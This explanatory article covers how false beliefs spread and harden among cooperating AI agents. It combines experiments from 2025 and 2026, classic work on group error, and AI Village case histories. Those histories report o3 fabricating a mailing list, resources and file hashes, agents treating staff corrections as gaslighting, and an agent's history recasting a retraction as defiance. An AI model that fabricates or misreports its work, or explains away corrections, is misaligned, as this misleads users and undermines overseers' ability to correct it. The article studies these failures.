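# Error reinforcement and shared false beliefs among cooperating AI agents

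## How one agent's mistake becomes another agent's fact

Error reinforcement among AI agents occurs when a mistake becomes more firmly held or more exaggerated as several agents repeat it, endorse it or build on it. It often starts with a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Once several agents treat the statement as established, they have a shared false belief, and work that relies on it can go wrong even if every agent does its part competently.

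The problem has grown as more agents are deployed in teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed several products that use such teams, including the programming tool Claude Code, which hands subtasks to subagents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) called it plausible that interactions between agents will come to outnumber those that involve people. A second agent can catch an error that the first one missed, but it can also accept the error and make it look confirmed. When a group of agents removes errors and when it multiplies them is an empirical question, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

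### What an agent has in front of it

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a terminal. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text that the surrounding software puts into its prompt. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running public project in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals together. At the start of a session, the prompt contains the agent's identity, its tools, its current goal, recent chat messages, a limited history of its computer use and its memory file, which holds notes the agent wrote for itself in earlier sessions. The agent reasons about what to do, takes a single action, such as a click or a chat message, and repeats. After 40 actions, it must decide what to add to the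 memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

An agent that later reads its memory file cannot tell whether a line came from a document, a guess or another agent unless it recorded the source when it wrote the line.

Agents communicate through group chats, shared files and task assignments. A message in a group chat goes to everyone at once. An agent may read an entry in a shared document or spreadsheet days after the author's reasons for it have disappeared from every agent's prompt. A manager agent (also called an orchestrator, supervisor or CEO) assigns, approves or reviews the work of subordinate agents, and each may see little of the other's work beyond the instruction and the report. Each channel can carry a correction or a mistake. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about dense networks of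 agents, which speed up the exchange of information but also give unsupported claims more paths to spread.

### An order for cushions

Suppose a small furniture shop runs a sourcing agent, a stock-planning agent, a sales agent, and a manager agent that approves spending. The shop wants 400 garden cushions for a sale that opens in two weeks. The sourcing agent has to enter the supplier's delivery time in a shared spreadsheet but finds none on the supplier's website. It reasons that other textile firms deliver in about ten days, so this one probably does too, and enters "10 days". At the end of the session, it adds "Cushion supplier delivers in 10 days" to its memory file.

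The next morning the planning agent reads the spreadsheet and posts in the chat that the cushions take ten days to arrive. While drafting the purchase proposal, the sales agent finds the figure in both places and writes that sourcing and planning have confirmed it. The manager agent sees two confirmations of the delivery time and approves the order. The planning agent then enters the arrival date in the calendar as approved, although the supplier actually needs six weeks.

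The agents came to treat the guess as fact through four routes, which usually occur together but have different causes.

### Relaying

Errors spread most simply when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, as when a planning agent copies a wrong figure. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studies this by splitting each agent's answer into individual claims and tracking factual errors from one agent to the next. This method can also show errors fading or agents recovering from them.

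The receiving agent often gets little warning that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Even when hedges appeared, they were a weak signal, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The study also included questions that left out something the model needed to know, which is roughly the sourcing agent's position when it had a blank to fill. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption or noted the gap first.

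Copying alone does not make a mistake worse. In *EAIR*, a framework from LMU Munich and Microsoft for testing how agents fail in company workflows, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that makes up a figure and a second agent that repeats it word for word, with its source and hedges intact. They class this as one agent's failure plus transport. In their view, the interaction contributes only when it changes the figure's status or effect, for instance when a database marks the number as checked, a summary leaves out who supplied it, or a manager approves something because of it. The distinction is a good one, though the planning agent only copied the mistake and the sales agent still counted that copy as a second "confirmation".

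### Loss of uncertainty

The sourcing agent used the word "probably" only in its reasoning. The cell for delivery times had no place for that qualifier, and the memory file recorded only the conclusion.

Ma and colleagues measured this loss in a simulated sales process. A finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Six agents in different roles then turn the discussion into summaries, customer records, forecasts and an email. Of the 146 first summaries that could be scored, 137 (93.8%) left out the manager's hedge, while the scope of the request came through almost unchanged at every step. In 50 runs, two records later disagreed about the state of the discount. The agent that merged them chose the more committal version in 41 of those runs and flagged the contradiction in none of the 50. Distortions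 appeared in 96 of 150 runs, but agents caught 60 of them before they reached the customer.

Models also tend to make claims sound more certain when they rewrite text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Most were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the expressed certainty than to lower it. With the radiology sentences, the effect grew with repeated paraphrasing. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the shift came at the first rewrite.

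*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how losing a hedge affects later decisions. Kwon gave two commercial memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that a user called Alice had been promoted. In every trial, both tools recorded it as a flat statement that she had administrator rights; a store that kept the original wording never did. Kwon then gave five models the false claim in different phrasings and had them rule on access requests. Given the flat statement, the models wrongly granted Alice access in 81% of requests. Given "Alice is probably an admin", two Claude models never did so, and the other three did in between 24% and 40% of requests. Hedges therefore help, though imperfectly, when memory preserves them.

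### Counting agreement as evidence

The sales agent found the same number twice and treated the second occurrence as support for the first. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this false corroboration, which means mistaking several records derived from one source for independent agreement.

A little arithmetic shows the size of the mistake. Say that a report is right 65% of the time and that beforehand both possible answers were equally likely. One report then justifies 65% confidence. Three independent reports that agree multiply the odds of 0.65 to 0.35 three times, which gives about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. If two of the three are copies of the first, the right figure is still 65%. Between these extremes lie reports that share a source but add some errors of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one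 source are worth, counted in independent reports, as the correlation between them rises:

| Correlation between reports from one source | Worth of three agreeing reports |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Besides copying, agents can end up low in this table through correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If the planning agent had guessed for itself instead of opening the spreadsheet, it might well have guessed ten days too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, document collection or upstream tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages appear to. An endorsement carries no information at all when it is sycophantic, meaning that the agent agrees with what another party said because they said it, without checking.

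*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models treat repeated reports as additional evidence. It showed four models false claims about invented people, so they had only the news reports in the prompt to go on. When one report became three identical reprints under different outlets' names, phi4, a small Microsoft model, went from accepting 21% of the false claims to accepting 90%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. A note that the identical reports all came from one wire story cut Gemini's acceptance to zero, but a similar note on the reworded reports cut it only to 36%. Agents usually put things in their own words, so the reworded case is closer to the shop example.

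These were older models, each reading news on its own. Shao and colleagues tested later models with prompts that stated how dependent the reports were on one another. When reports from one source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined them almost perfectly without help, and telling them to count each source only once made their answers worse. A capable model can evidently combine reports well when it is told where they came from. The sales agent did not have that information, because nothing in the chat message showed that the planning agent had taken its figure from the spreadsheet.

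### Deference to a role

The manager agent accepted the delivery time partly because the sourcing agent is responsible for delivery times. After the approval, the other agents defer to the manager, so an agent that doubts the delivery time now has to doubt its manager too.

Ma and colleagues isolated this effect with a simulated outage. An upstream agent blames an outside vendor, while the logs point to an internal change, and a reviewer agent may inspect the records before it publishes a finding. When the claim came from an intern, 1.7% of the reviewers publicly blamed the vendor. When the same claim came from a vice president with control over the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, 20.0% did. Reviewers almost never published something they privately disbelieved. They looked at less evidence. Across all 480 runs, 438 reviewers opened at least one relevant record, and two of those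 went on to blame the vendor; of the 42 who opened none, 37 did. (The reviewers chose for themselves whether to look, so the gap may not be due to looking alone.)

It is unsettled whether the title or the power behind it causes the errors. In a follow-up of 48 runs, power over the reviewer raised errors by 25 percentage points and the title alone did not raise them, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. *Belief in Authority* (2026) traced the bias to role labels, in discussions where agents in authoritative roles held their positions and the others gave way. The outage test included simulated career penalties for opposing a powerful colleague, which may account for some of the difference.

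One email to the supplier would have stopped the cushion order on any of the four routes. The email would have been an external check, which tests a claim against something outside the group's own statements, such as a log, a bank balance or a proof checker. In Kwon's access test, letting the agent consult a staff directory reduced wrongful grants to zero in the three models tested, though the directory was correct by design. Telling the agents to distrust the memory also prevented wrongful grants, but only because they then refused to decide anything, even when the memory was right.

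### Error, deceit and attack

The sourcing agent in the furniture shop had lost track of the difference between what it had found and what it had supposed. Nobody in the shop lied, since a lie requires an intention to deceive. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports a search for such intentions in 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. The search found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so. That number is a minimum, because the search could find only intentions that appeared in the summaries. Other false statements came with no stated intent to fabricate. OpenAI's o3, for example, habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later forgot that the data was fake.

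Collusion differs from error reinforcement because the colluding agents gain from it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts sellers that keep prices high together in the same category as agents that misreport private information for their own profit. It puts undue influence by a majority or an authority in a separate category, where the group converges for bad reasons but no member acts selfishly. Better incentives might help with price-fixing, but they would do little to prevent this second kind of failure.

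Manipulation by outsiders is the hardest of these to distinguish from plain error, since an attacker can use the same routes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read a shared feed and accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under majority voting and under review by a judge that had the original material. False beliefs can also spread by these routes without an attacker. In one of Kwon's tests, Alice had once been an administrator, and the memory tools never received the update when that changed. Between 69% and 75% of requests were then wrongly granted. Keeping the original hedge in memory would help in a case like that, but it would not stop an attacker, who can write a confident lie from the start.

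### Field evidence and controlled evidence

Some of what researchers know about this comes from field deployments, which put agents to work in the world for weeks or months and record what happens. Examples include the AI Village and Anthropic's Project Vend, in which agents ran a small shop. Kozobarich likens the Village to a field site, and Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs, meaning they show that a behavior can occur in conditions nobody scripted to produce it, but not how often it occurs. Each model in the Village has a single instance with its own accumulated memory, so a habit may come from the model or from that instance's history, and a rerun might go quite differently.

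Controlled experiments run the same task many times and change one thing. Huang and colleagues keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives constant and vary factors such as who can talk to whom or whether one agent has a mark of authority. The comparison of the intern with the vice president works the same way, so it supports a causal claim that no single episode in the field could. But that comparison uses one invented outage, and the 93.8% figure for lost hedges comes from one invented discount request, so neither result is an estimate for offices in general. Kwon gives a similar warning about the access tests, whose rates come from hand-built scenarios.

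Scoring is also difficult because experiments of this size often use another model to mark the results. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that compared agents' messages with reference facts in a travel-planning task. When an agent reported that a teammate had named the wrong airport, the judge could mark the reporting agent down because its message contained the wrong airport. A team that often corrected its own errors would therefore appear to be hallucinating.

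## Before 2025: what theory and experiments said about errors in human groups

Economists, psychologists and organization theorists had learned a good deal about how individual mistakes combine in groups long before language models worked in teams. Some of their results are mathematical and hold for any decision makers, human or not, that meet the assumptions. Others come from experiments on people and may depend on human tendencies, such as embarrassment or attachment to a first opinion.

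### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between a right answer and a wrong one. Every member must be equally likely to be right, and their errors must be independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each member is right more than half the time, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as it grows. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the group less accurate, so a single person does best.

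If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such judges, the majority is right in 94.2%. But if the three judges always err on the same cases, the extra votes only repeat the first one, and the majority is still right in only 80%.

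Most real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose that one case in ten contains a trap that fools every judge, such as a good forgery, and that errors on the other cases are independent. To be right 80% of the time overall, each judge must be right on 88.9% of the ordinary cases. A majority of three then gets 96.6% of the ordinary cases right, which is 86.9% of all cases. Even a thousand such judges could not exceed 90%, because they would all get the trap cases wrong.

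| How the three judges' errors are related | Majority is right | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 89.6% | 1.5% |
| One case in ten fools everyone | 86.9% | 13.8% |
| Always the same errors | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The trap lowers the majority's accuracy by less than three percentage points, but it makes a unanimous verdict about nine times as likely to be wrong. It also makes the judges unanimous in 73% of cases instead of 52%, so someone who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the worse panel.

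### Adding a second reviewer

A vote between two answers treats both kinds of mistake alike. But someone who approves projects can either accept a bad one or reject a good one, and one error may be much more harmful than the other. The economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging reviewers in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) and analyzed them more fully in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project alone, and a project that one rejects goes to the other for review.

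If each reviewer passes a share p of projects of a given type, a hierarchy of two reviewers passes p × p and a polyarchy of two passes p × (2 − p). The table applies these formulas to reviewers who each pass 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of two | 81% | 4% |
| Polyarchy of two | 99% | 36% |
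| Two hierarchies of two, either of which can accept | 96.4% | 7.8% |

Requiring another approval therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the projects the reviewers disagree about. In this example, they disagree about 18% of good projects and 32% of bad ones. If half of all projects are good, and a bad one loses as much as a good one earns, nearly two thirds of the disputed projects are bad, so the hierarchy does better by rejecting them. Once good projects make up more than 64% of the total, most disputed projects are good, and the polyarchy does better by accepting them. If an organization's staff mostly propose good projects, adding a layer of approval will lose more from rejecting good projects than it saves by rejecting bad ones, unless the bad projects are unusually harmful.

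The four reviewers in the last row of the table, arranged in two pairs, do better than a single reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz showed that an organization can screen projects perfectly by nesting enough such layers, as long as its reviewers' judgments are better than random. In their model, the only obstacle is the cost of the reviewing.

Like the jury theorem, these results assume that reviewers make errors independently. A second reviewer with identical judgment would make the same decision as the first on every project. Under every arrangement in the table, the organization would then accept 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, so the extra reviews would only add cost and delay. If the reviewers' judgment overlaps only partly, so that the second approves half of the bad projects the first approved instead of a fifth, the hierarchy accepts 10% of bad projects, compared with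 4% for independent reviewers.

Sah and Stiglitz used a model without incentives, in which nobody lies or pursues a private interest, to show that an organization's structure alone changes how often it errs.

### Conclusions without their evidence

The Sah–Stiglitz model also limits reviewers to sharing a verdict of "good" or "bad" without their reasons, even if those reasons would have changed another reviewer's mind. This is a simplification, but organizations do much the same to save time. A director cannot read every test log, so an engineer reads the logs and reports whether the part works.

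The classic term for this is "uncertainty absorption", from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958; second edition, 1993). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The doubt drops out of the reports, as the sourcing agent's "probably" did in the furniture shop, and people further up the organization plan without knowing about it.

Reports that leave out uncertainty can mislead when a plan depends on several of them. Suppose a product launch needs parts from three departments. Each department head thinks there is an 80% chance of being ready but reports "we will be ready", so the director will probably go ahead. If the three departments' delays are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Each department head exaggerated only a little, but the director couldn't calculate the combined chance because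 the reports didn't include the probabilities.

Uncertainty absorption also limits what a superior can check. With the logs, the director could find a mistake in the engineer's reading of them. A director who is told only that "the part works" has to rely on weaker tests, such as whether the statement fits with other reports and whether the engineer is usually reliable. The director's approval then adds little to the engineer's own judgment, even if the director would have read the logs differently.

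### Following those who went before

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the second reviewer judges each project afresh, but in practice reviewers often know what others decided. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected a paper has some reason to think less of it, and one who hears of two rejections has more. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can lead to an informational cascade, which occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to follow them regardless of the person's own information.

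Imagine farmers who decide one after another whether to plant a new seed. Before any trials, the seed is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer runs a private trial, which points to the right answer 75% of the time. The farmers can see what earlier farmers planted but not their trial results. Suppose the new seed is actually worse.

1. The first farmer gets a misleading trial result and plants the new seed.
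2. The second farmer infers from this that the first trial favored the new seed. His own trial misleads him too, so he plants it. (Had his trial favored the old seed, the evidence would have been balanced, and he would have tossed a coin.)
3. The third farmer's trial correctly favors the old seed. It cancels out the first farmer's result, but the second farmer's choice still counts for something, so she plants the new seed.
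4. The fourth farmer realizes that the third would have planted the new seed whatever her trial had shown. Her choice tells him nothing, which puts him in exactly her position, and he plants the new seed as well. So does everyone after him.

If each farmer's trial is right 75% of the time, a long line of farmers settles on the correct seed about 81% of the time and the wrong one about 19%. A majority vote among three farmers who couldn't see one another's choices would be right 84% of the time. A thousand people who decide in turn can therefore do worse than three who decide separately, because choices after the first few add no new information.

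Each of these farmers makes the best choice given what he or she can see, so teaching them to think more carefully would not help. Showing them the results of earlier trials would help, because later farmers would keep adding to a common pool of evidence, and a long enough run of good trials would outweigh early bad results. Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggested that it may be better for a number of people to decide before anyone sees what the others chose.

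The order in which people decide also matters, and a group can do worse because its best-informed member goes first. If the first person is slightly better informed than everyone else, the second defers to them and the whole line copies a single opinion. For example, if the first farmer's trials are right 76% of the time and everyone else's 75%, the entire line is right 76% of the time. If the first farmer's trials are right only 74% of the time, the second trusts his own trial, later farmers learn from both, and the line ends up right about 86% of the time.

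Cascades are easy to break, however. Even when a thousand people are doing the same thing, their agreement rests on a lead of about two choices, so one public fact, even one less reliable than a single farmer's trial, can be enough to make later people consult their own information again. With the same 75% trials, publishing an average of one extra result per thousand people raises the chance of ending up in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and publishing ten raises it to 98%. The mathematics assumes that people know how little evidence is behind the crowd's behavior. People who treated each new follower as fresh evidence would become more certain as the crowd grew, and changing their minds would take much more.

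### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion should solve the farmers' problem, since people who talk can exchange reasons as well as choices. In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each juror sees two facts against the suspect and one in favor, so they vote unanimously for "guilty". If they told each other everything they knew, they would have three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones. Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts that everyone shares favor the wrong option and the facts that single members hold favor the right one.

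Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups find the right option. University students read about three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate's profile had 16 items. Candidate A's had eight good points and four bad ones, B's and C's had four of each, and the remaining items were neutral. In some groups every member read the full profiles, while in others the experimenters divided the information among the members. In one version, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one bad one. Together, the four members still had the complete profiles. The experimenters had told everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

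When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose candidate A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the facts were split among members. In the version that favored B, the worse candidate, discussion raised support for B among individual students from 61% to 75%. After the discussion, students remembered more of the winner's good points, although most of them had already read those points, but they did not learn the bad points that would have changed their minds.

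Stasser and Titus gave two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up, even if nobody is biased. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. *Making better decisions in groups* describes a similar risk for grant panels, whose members come from different fields and may discuss what they can all judge, such as an applicant's track record, and neglect what only one of them understands.

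Disagreement alone did not lead most groups to choose A. In a third set of groups, the experimenters split the material so that some members initially favored B and others C, hoping that the argument would bring out A's merits. In this set, 12% of groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which most members initially favored B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A despite the split material happened to have at least two members who preferred A from the start.

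Many later experiments found the same pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer, but mostly about what everyone already knew. The failure isn't just a matter of motivation. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had identical goals and were paid for good decisions, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

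People may choose badly even when every fact has been shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people individual information and then had them read a record of a discussion in which the participants had exchanged every fact. The readers had no group to hurry or pressure them, yet they hardly ever found the best option, because they had formed a preference from their own partial information and judged the new facts in its light. This complicates the remedy for cascades, since making up one's mind before hearing from others keeps judgments independent but can also bias how people judge what they hear later.

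### Waiting for somebody else

A mistake may also survive because everyone who notices it assumes someone else will deal with it. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) studied this with an emergency instead of an error. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom that allowed only one microphone to work at a time. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a violent seizure and begged for help. Some students believed only they could hear it. Others believed one or four more people were listening, but could not tell what those people were doing.

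Of the students who thought they were alone, 85% went for help before the recording ended. The rate fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. (The 85% and 31% groups had only 13 students each, so those rates are rough.) The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that students who believed others were listening felt less responsible and less exposed to blame, and could suppose that somebody had already acted. The students said that the presence of others had made no difference.

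If each of n listeners helps independently with probability P, the victim's chance of being helped by at least one is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. At these rates, that chance is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each extra listener reduced the help from the others by about as much as he or she added. Help also came later in larger groups. The victim's chance of having been helped within 45 seconds was about 50% with a single listener and zero with five.

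The same effect could cancel the benefit of a second review. In the earlier example, each reviewer let through 20% of bad projects. If each relaxes because the other is checking too, and lets through 45%, a hierarchy of two accepts 45% of 45%, or about 20%. Their judgments are still independent, but the organization is no better protected than it would be with one careful reviewer.

### Predictions for copies of one model

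Copies of one language model share their training, so their errors are probably correlated, but chance and different prompts can still lead them to different answers. The jury theorem predicts that voting among the copies will remove errors that vary from copy to copy but not errors that they all make. Adding copies should improve accuracy quickly at first and then hardly at all. A unanimous vote by the copies should be less trustworthy than one by equally accurate people with different backgrounds.

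A manager agent built from the same model as its subordinates should miss most of the errors that come from their shared training, especially if it reads only their conclusions. It should do better when it examines something the subordinates have not seen. In the furniture shop, the manager would have been a useful second reviewer if it had emailed the supplier, even if it reasoned exactly as the sourcing agent did. A different model could also help as manager, to the extent that it errs on different cases.

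When agents post to a shared chat in turn, the earliest confident message should have far more influence than its accuracy warrants. Better reasoning alone would not protect more capable agents from this, since the farmers in the cascade reasoned perfectly. Having every agent write down an answer before reading the chat should help, though again only with errors that the copies do not share. A single outside fact should be enough to make the group reconsider a false belief if its members recognize that most of their agreement is imitation. But if they treat every repetition as new support, the belief should harden the longer they talk, and "error reinforcement" then describes the process better than "cascade" does.

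The experiments on people are a less certain guide to how AI agents behave. Language models lack people's physical stress reactions, and only experiments can show whether they defend a first opinion as people do, perhaps because they learned from human writing. But part of the hidden-profile problem doesn't depend on human psychology. A fact in four agents' prompts has four chances to come up, compared with one for a fact in a single prompt, so agents with different documents should tend to discuss what they have in common unless someone makes each agent list the information that only it has. Diffusion of responsibility could likewise arise simply because each agent reasonably guesses that another is handling the problem. If so, asking five agents to watch for errors may protect a team no better than assigning the job to one named agent.

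## Spring and summer 2025: the contact list that did not exist

In April 2025, AI Digest, a charity that tries to show people what current AI can do, started the AI Village by putting four agents in a group chat and asking them to choose a good cause and raise money for it. They raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project. For their second goal, the agents decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. While organizing the party, they came to share a false belief and spent about a sixth of their working time on it.

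### The Village in mid-2025

For most of the second goal, the four agents were o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. They worked two hours every weekday, each with its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent's prompt includes its own recent actions but not the other agents' screens, so it can only check whether another agent really did something by asking or by looking for itself.

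The Village's agents now consolidate their memory after about 40 actions, but in mid-2025 they could write to it more often. In *The AI Village*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from that summer, AI Digest's founder Adam Binksmith said that an agent could add a line to its memory file after each chat message it sent or each session on its computer. One agent's claim in the chat could therefore end up in all four agents' memory files on the same day.

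Viewers could also write in the chat until AI Digest closed it to them later that summer. Some helped the agents with passwords and links, while others sent them on pointless errands or tried to trick them. The chat did not label staff messages, so the agents had to remember who Binksmith and his colleague were. Opus 4 kept a list in its memory of people who had been helpful and people it should not trust.

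### Ninety-three guests

o3 had invented things before the list. On 15 May, when the agents were looking at rooms that cost between $460 and $920, it proposed charging the shared Village credit card. AI Digest records that Binksmith told them there was no such card, and that they switched at once to crowdfunding and ticket sales. Within days, though, o3 was using an invented budget to search for venues. It also claimed to have a phone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before finding out that the venue cost $7,500.

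AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives the fullest account of what came next. After the staff told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park, the agents chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet made a sign-up form. Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, for no reason that AI Digest could see, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet thought this meant creating the list, and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" ("RESONANCE" was the title of the story).

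There was now an empty file with the right name, which is what a lost list would look like. All four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents. At one point o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that did not exist. Several people in the chat repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus tried to rebuild the list from the addresses in its own mailbox and got a mailing list of the four agents and the Village help desk. Sonnet's reconstruction also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

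Four days at two hours a day is eight hours, which fits Tekofsky's figure of more than eight hours per agent. The whole goal lasted 48 hours.

The dates are less certain. In the day-by-day log, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the agents are already looking for the list on 3 June. The recap places its invention after the choice of the park, which the log dates to 10 June. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the log's summary afterwards, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. The log also reproduces a message Binksmith sent on 13 June, five days before the party. The agents believed that their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost, and Binksmith told them this was "categorically" wrong. He explained that the responses were in their memory because one of them had probably "hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

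The agents finally accepted that the list had never existed. On 16 June, Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses. People had been signing up while the agents searched for the 93 supposed contacts. On 18 June, 23 people came to the park, where a volunteer read the story aloud and the audience voted on how it should continue.

One message had been enough to end the agents' belief in the credit card. They may have given it up more easily because the correction came the same day, before they had built plans on the card or had much time to copy it into their memory files. By the time people objected to the contact list, each agent could read about it in its own notes, and there was a file to go with it. Searching for the list could not settle whether it had ever existed, since an agent that finds nothing may conclude that the list is gone or is somewhere else. It was more useful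 to ask where 93 people could have left their addresses. The only place was the form, which one agent checked in a few clicks.

The four agents came from three companies, and only o3 made up the list. According to the recap, the other agents tended to take what o3 said at face value and write it into their memory as fact, so correlated errors do not explain why they believed in the list. Using models from different companies can protect a group against an error that one of them tends to make, but only if the others check the claim themselves.

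Gemini made artwork for the story with an image generator and emailed one picture to all the other agents. They ignored it, and Gemini then forgot about its art too. AI Digest did not know why the agents held on to the imaginary list but not the real pictures. One possible reason is that o3 had assigned the list to somebody as a task, while Gemini's email gave nobody anything to do.

### A correction taken for gaslighting

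Kozobarich describes an incident that sounds similar but ends differently. Some Village agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them that it did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs seemed to support them because they recorded the search and discussions about whether the document was real, but Kozobarich points out that this proved only that the agents had searched. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that described the incident as the time when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

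This may be the story of the contact list, but the published accounts are not enough to tell. Kozobarich gives no date and does not say what the document was. The search for the list lasted four days instead of one, and it ended with the agents admitting their mistake. The history does not help much, because its author probably was not there. According to AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, the agent of that name joined the Village on 26 January 2026 and wrote more than ten historical documents in one day for a time-capsule project. If it was writing about June 2025, it misreported a late retraction as defiance. Otherwise there were two missing documents, and in the second case the agents explained the correction away. Some later stories in the Village also persisted after staff corrected them, and those cases have better records of who said what.

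### Placeholders and a lost election

The mailing list fits o3's habit of making up placeholders. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3, with a fresh memory file and instructions to open a Twitter account, got stuck and made up a placeholder name and password. This was harmless as long as o3 remembered that they were placeholders. But each time it shortened its memory file, it could drop that detail and keep the name, which then looked like a real account's.

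To test this idea, Tekofsky compared how often the Village's models invented placeholder data and later forgot that it was fake. The article gives no counts, but o3 did this often, and no other agent made a habit of it. When AI Digest asked agents with fresh memories to build personal websites, o3 built its site about an invented person called Alex Doe. While writing the article, staff found another case, in which o3 had created "synthetic" data after failing to find the real data.

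In the interview, Binksmith said that o3 hallucinated more as time went on, but was unsure whether false entries were accumulating in its memory or the model simply tended to hallucinate. Binksmith tentatively suggested that the Village's setup contributed. In an ordinary chat, o3 could say that it was checking data and then answer straight away. In the Village, it first had to open a computer session to do the checking, and it may have skipped that step and produced something that sounded professional. Tekofsky reported at the end of 2025 that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had not invented resources such as a phone or a budget.

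o3 had many opportunities to mislead the other agents, because it had named itself operations lead early on and kept assigning them tasks. AI Digest's *o3* counts 192 requests from o3 to other agents, who agreed to 96% and carried out 71%. o3 also agreed to all 51 requests that others made of it, which suggests that village agents agreed to nearly any request, not just those from a leader. If they accept factual claims as readily as requests, three of them agreeing that a list exists is hardly any evidence that it does.

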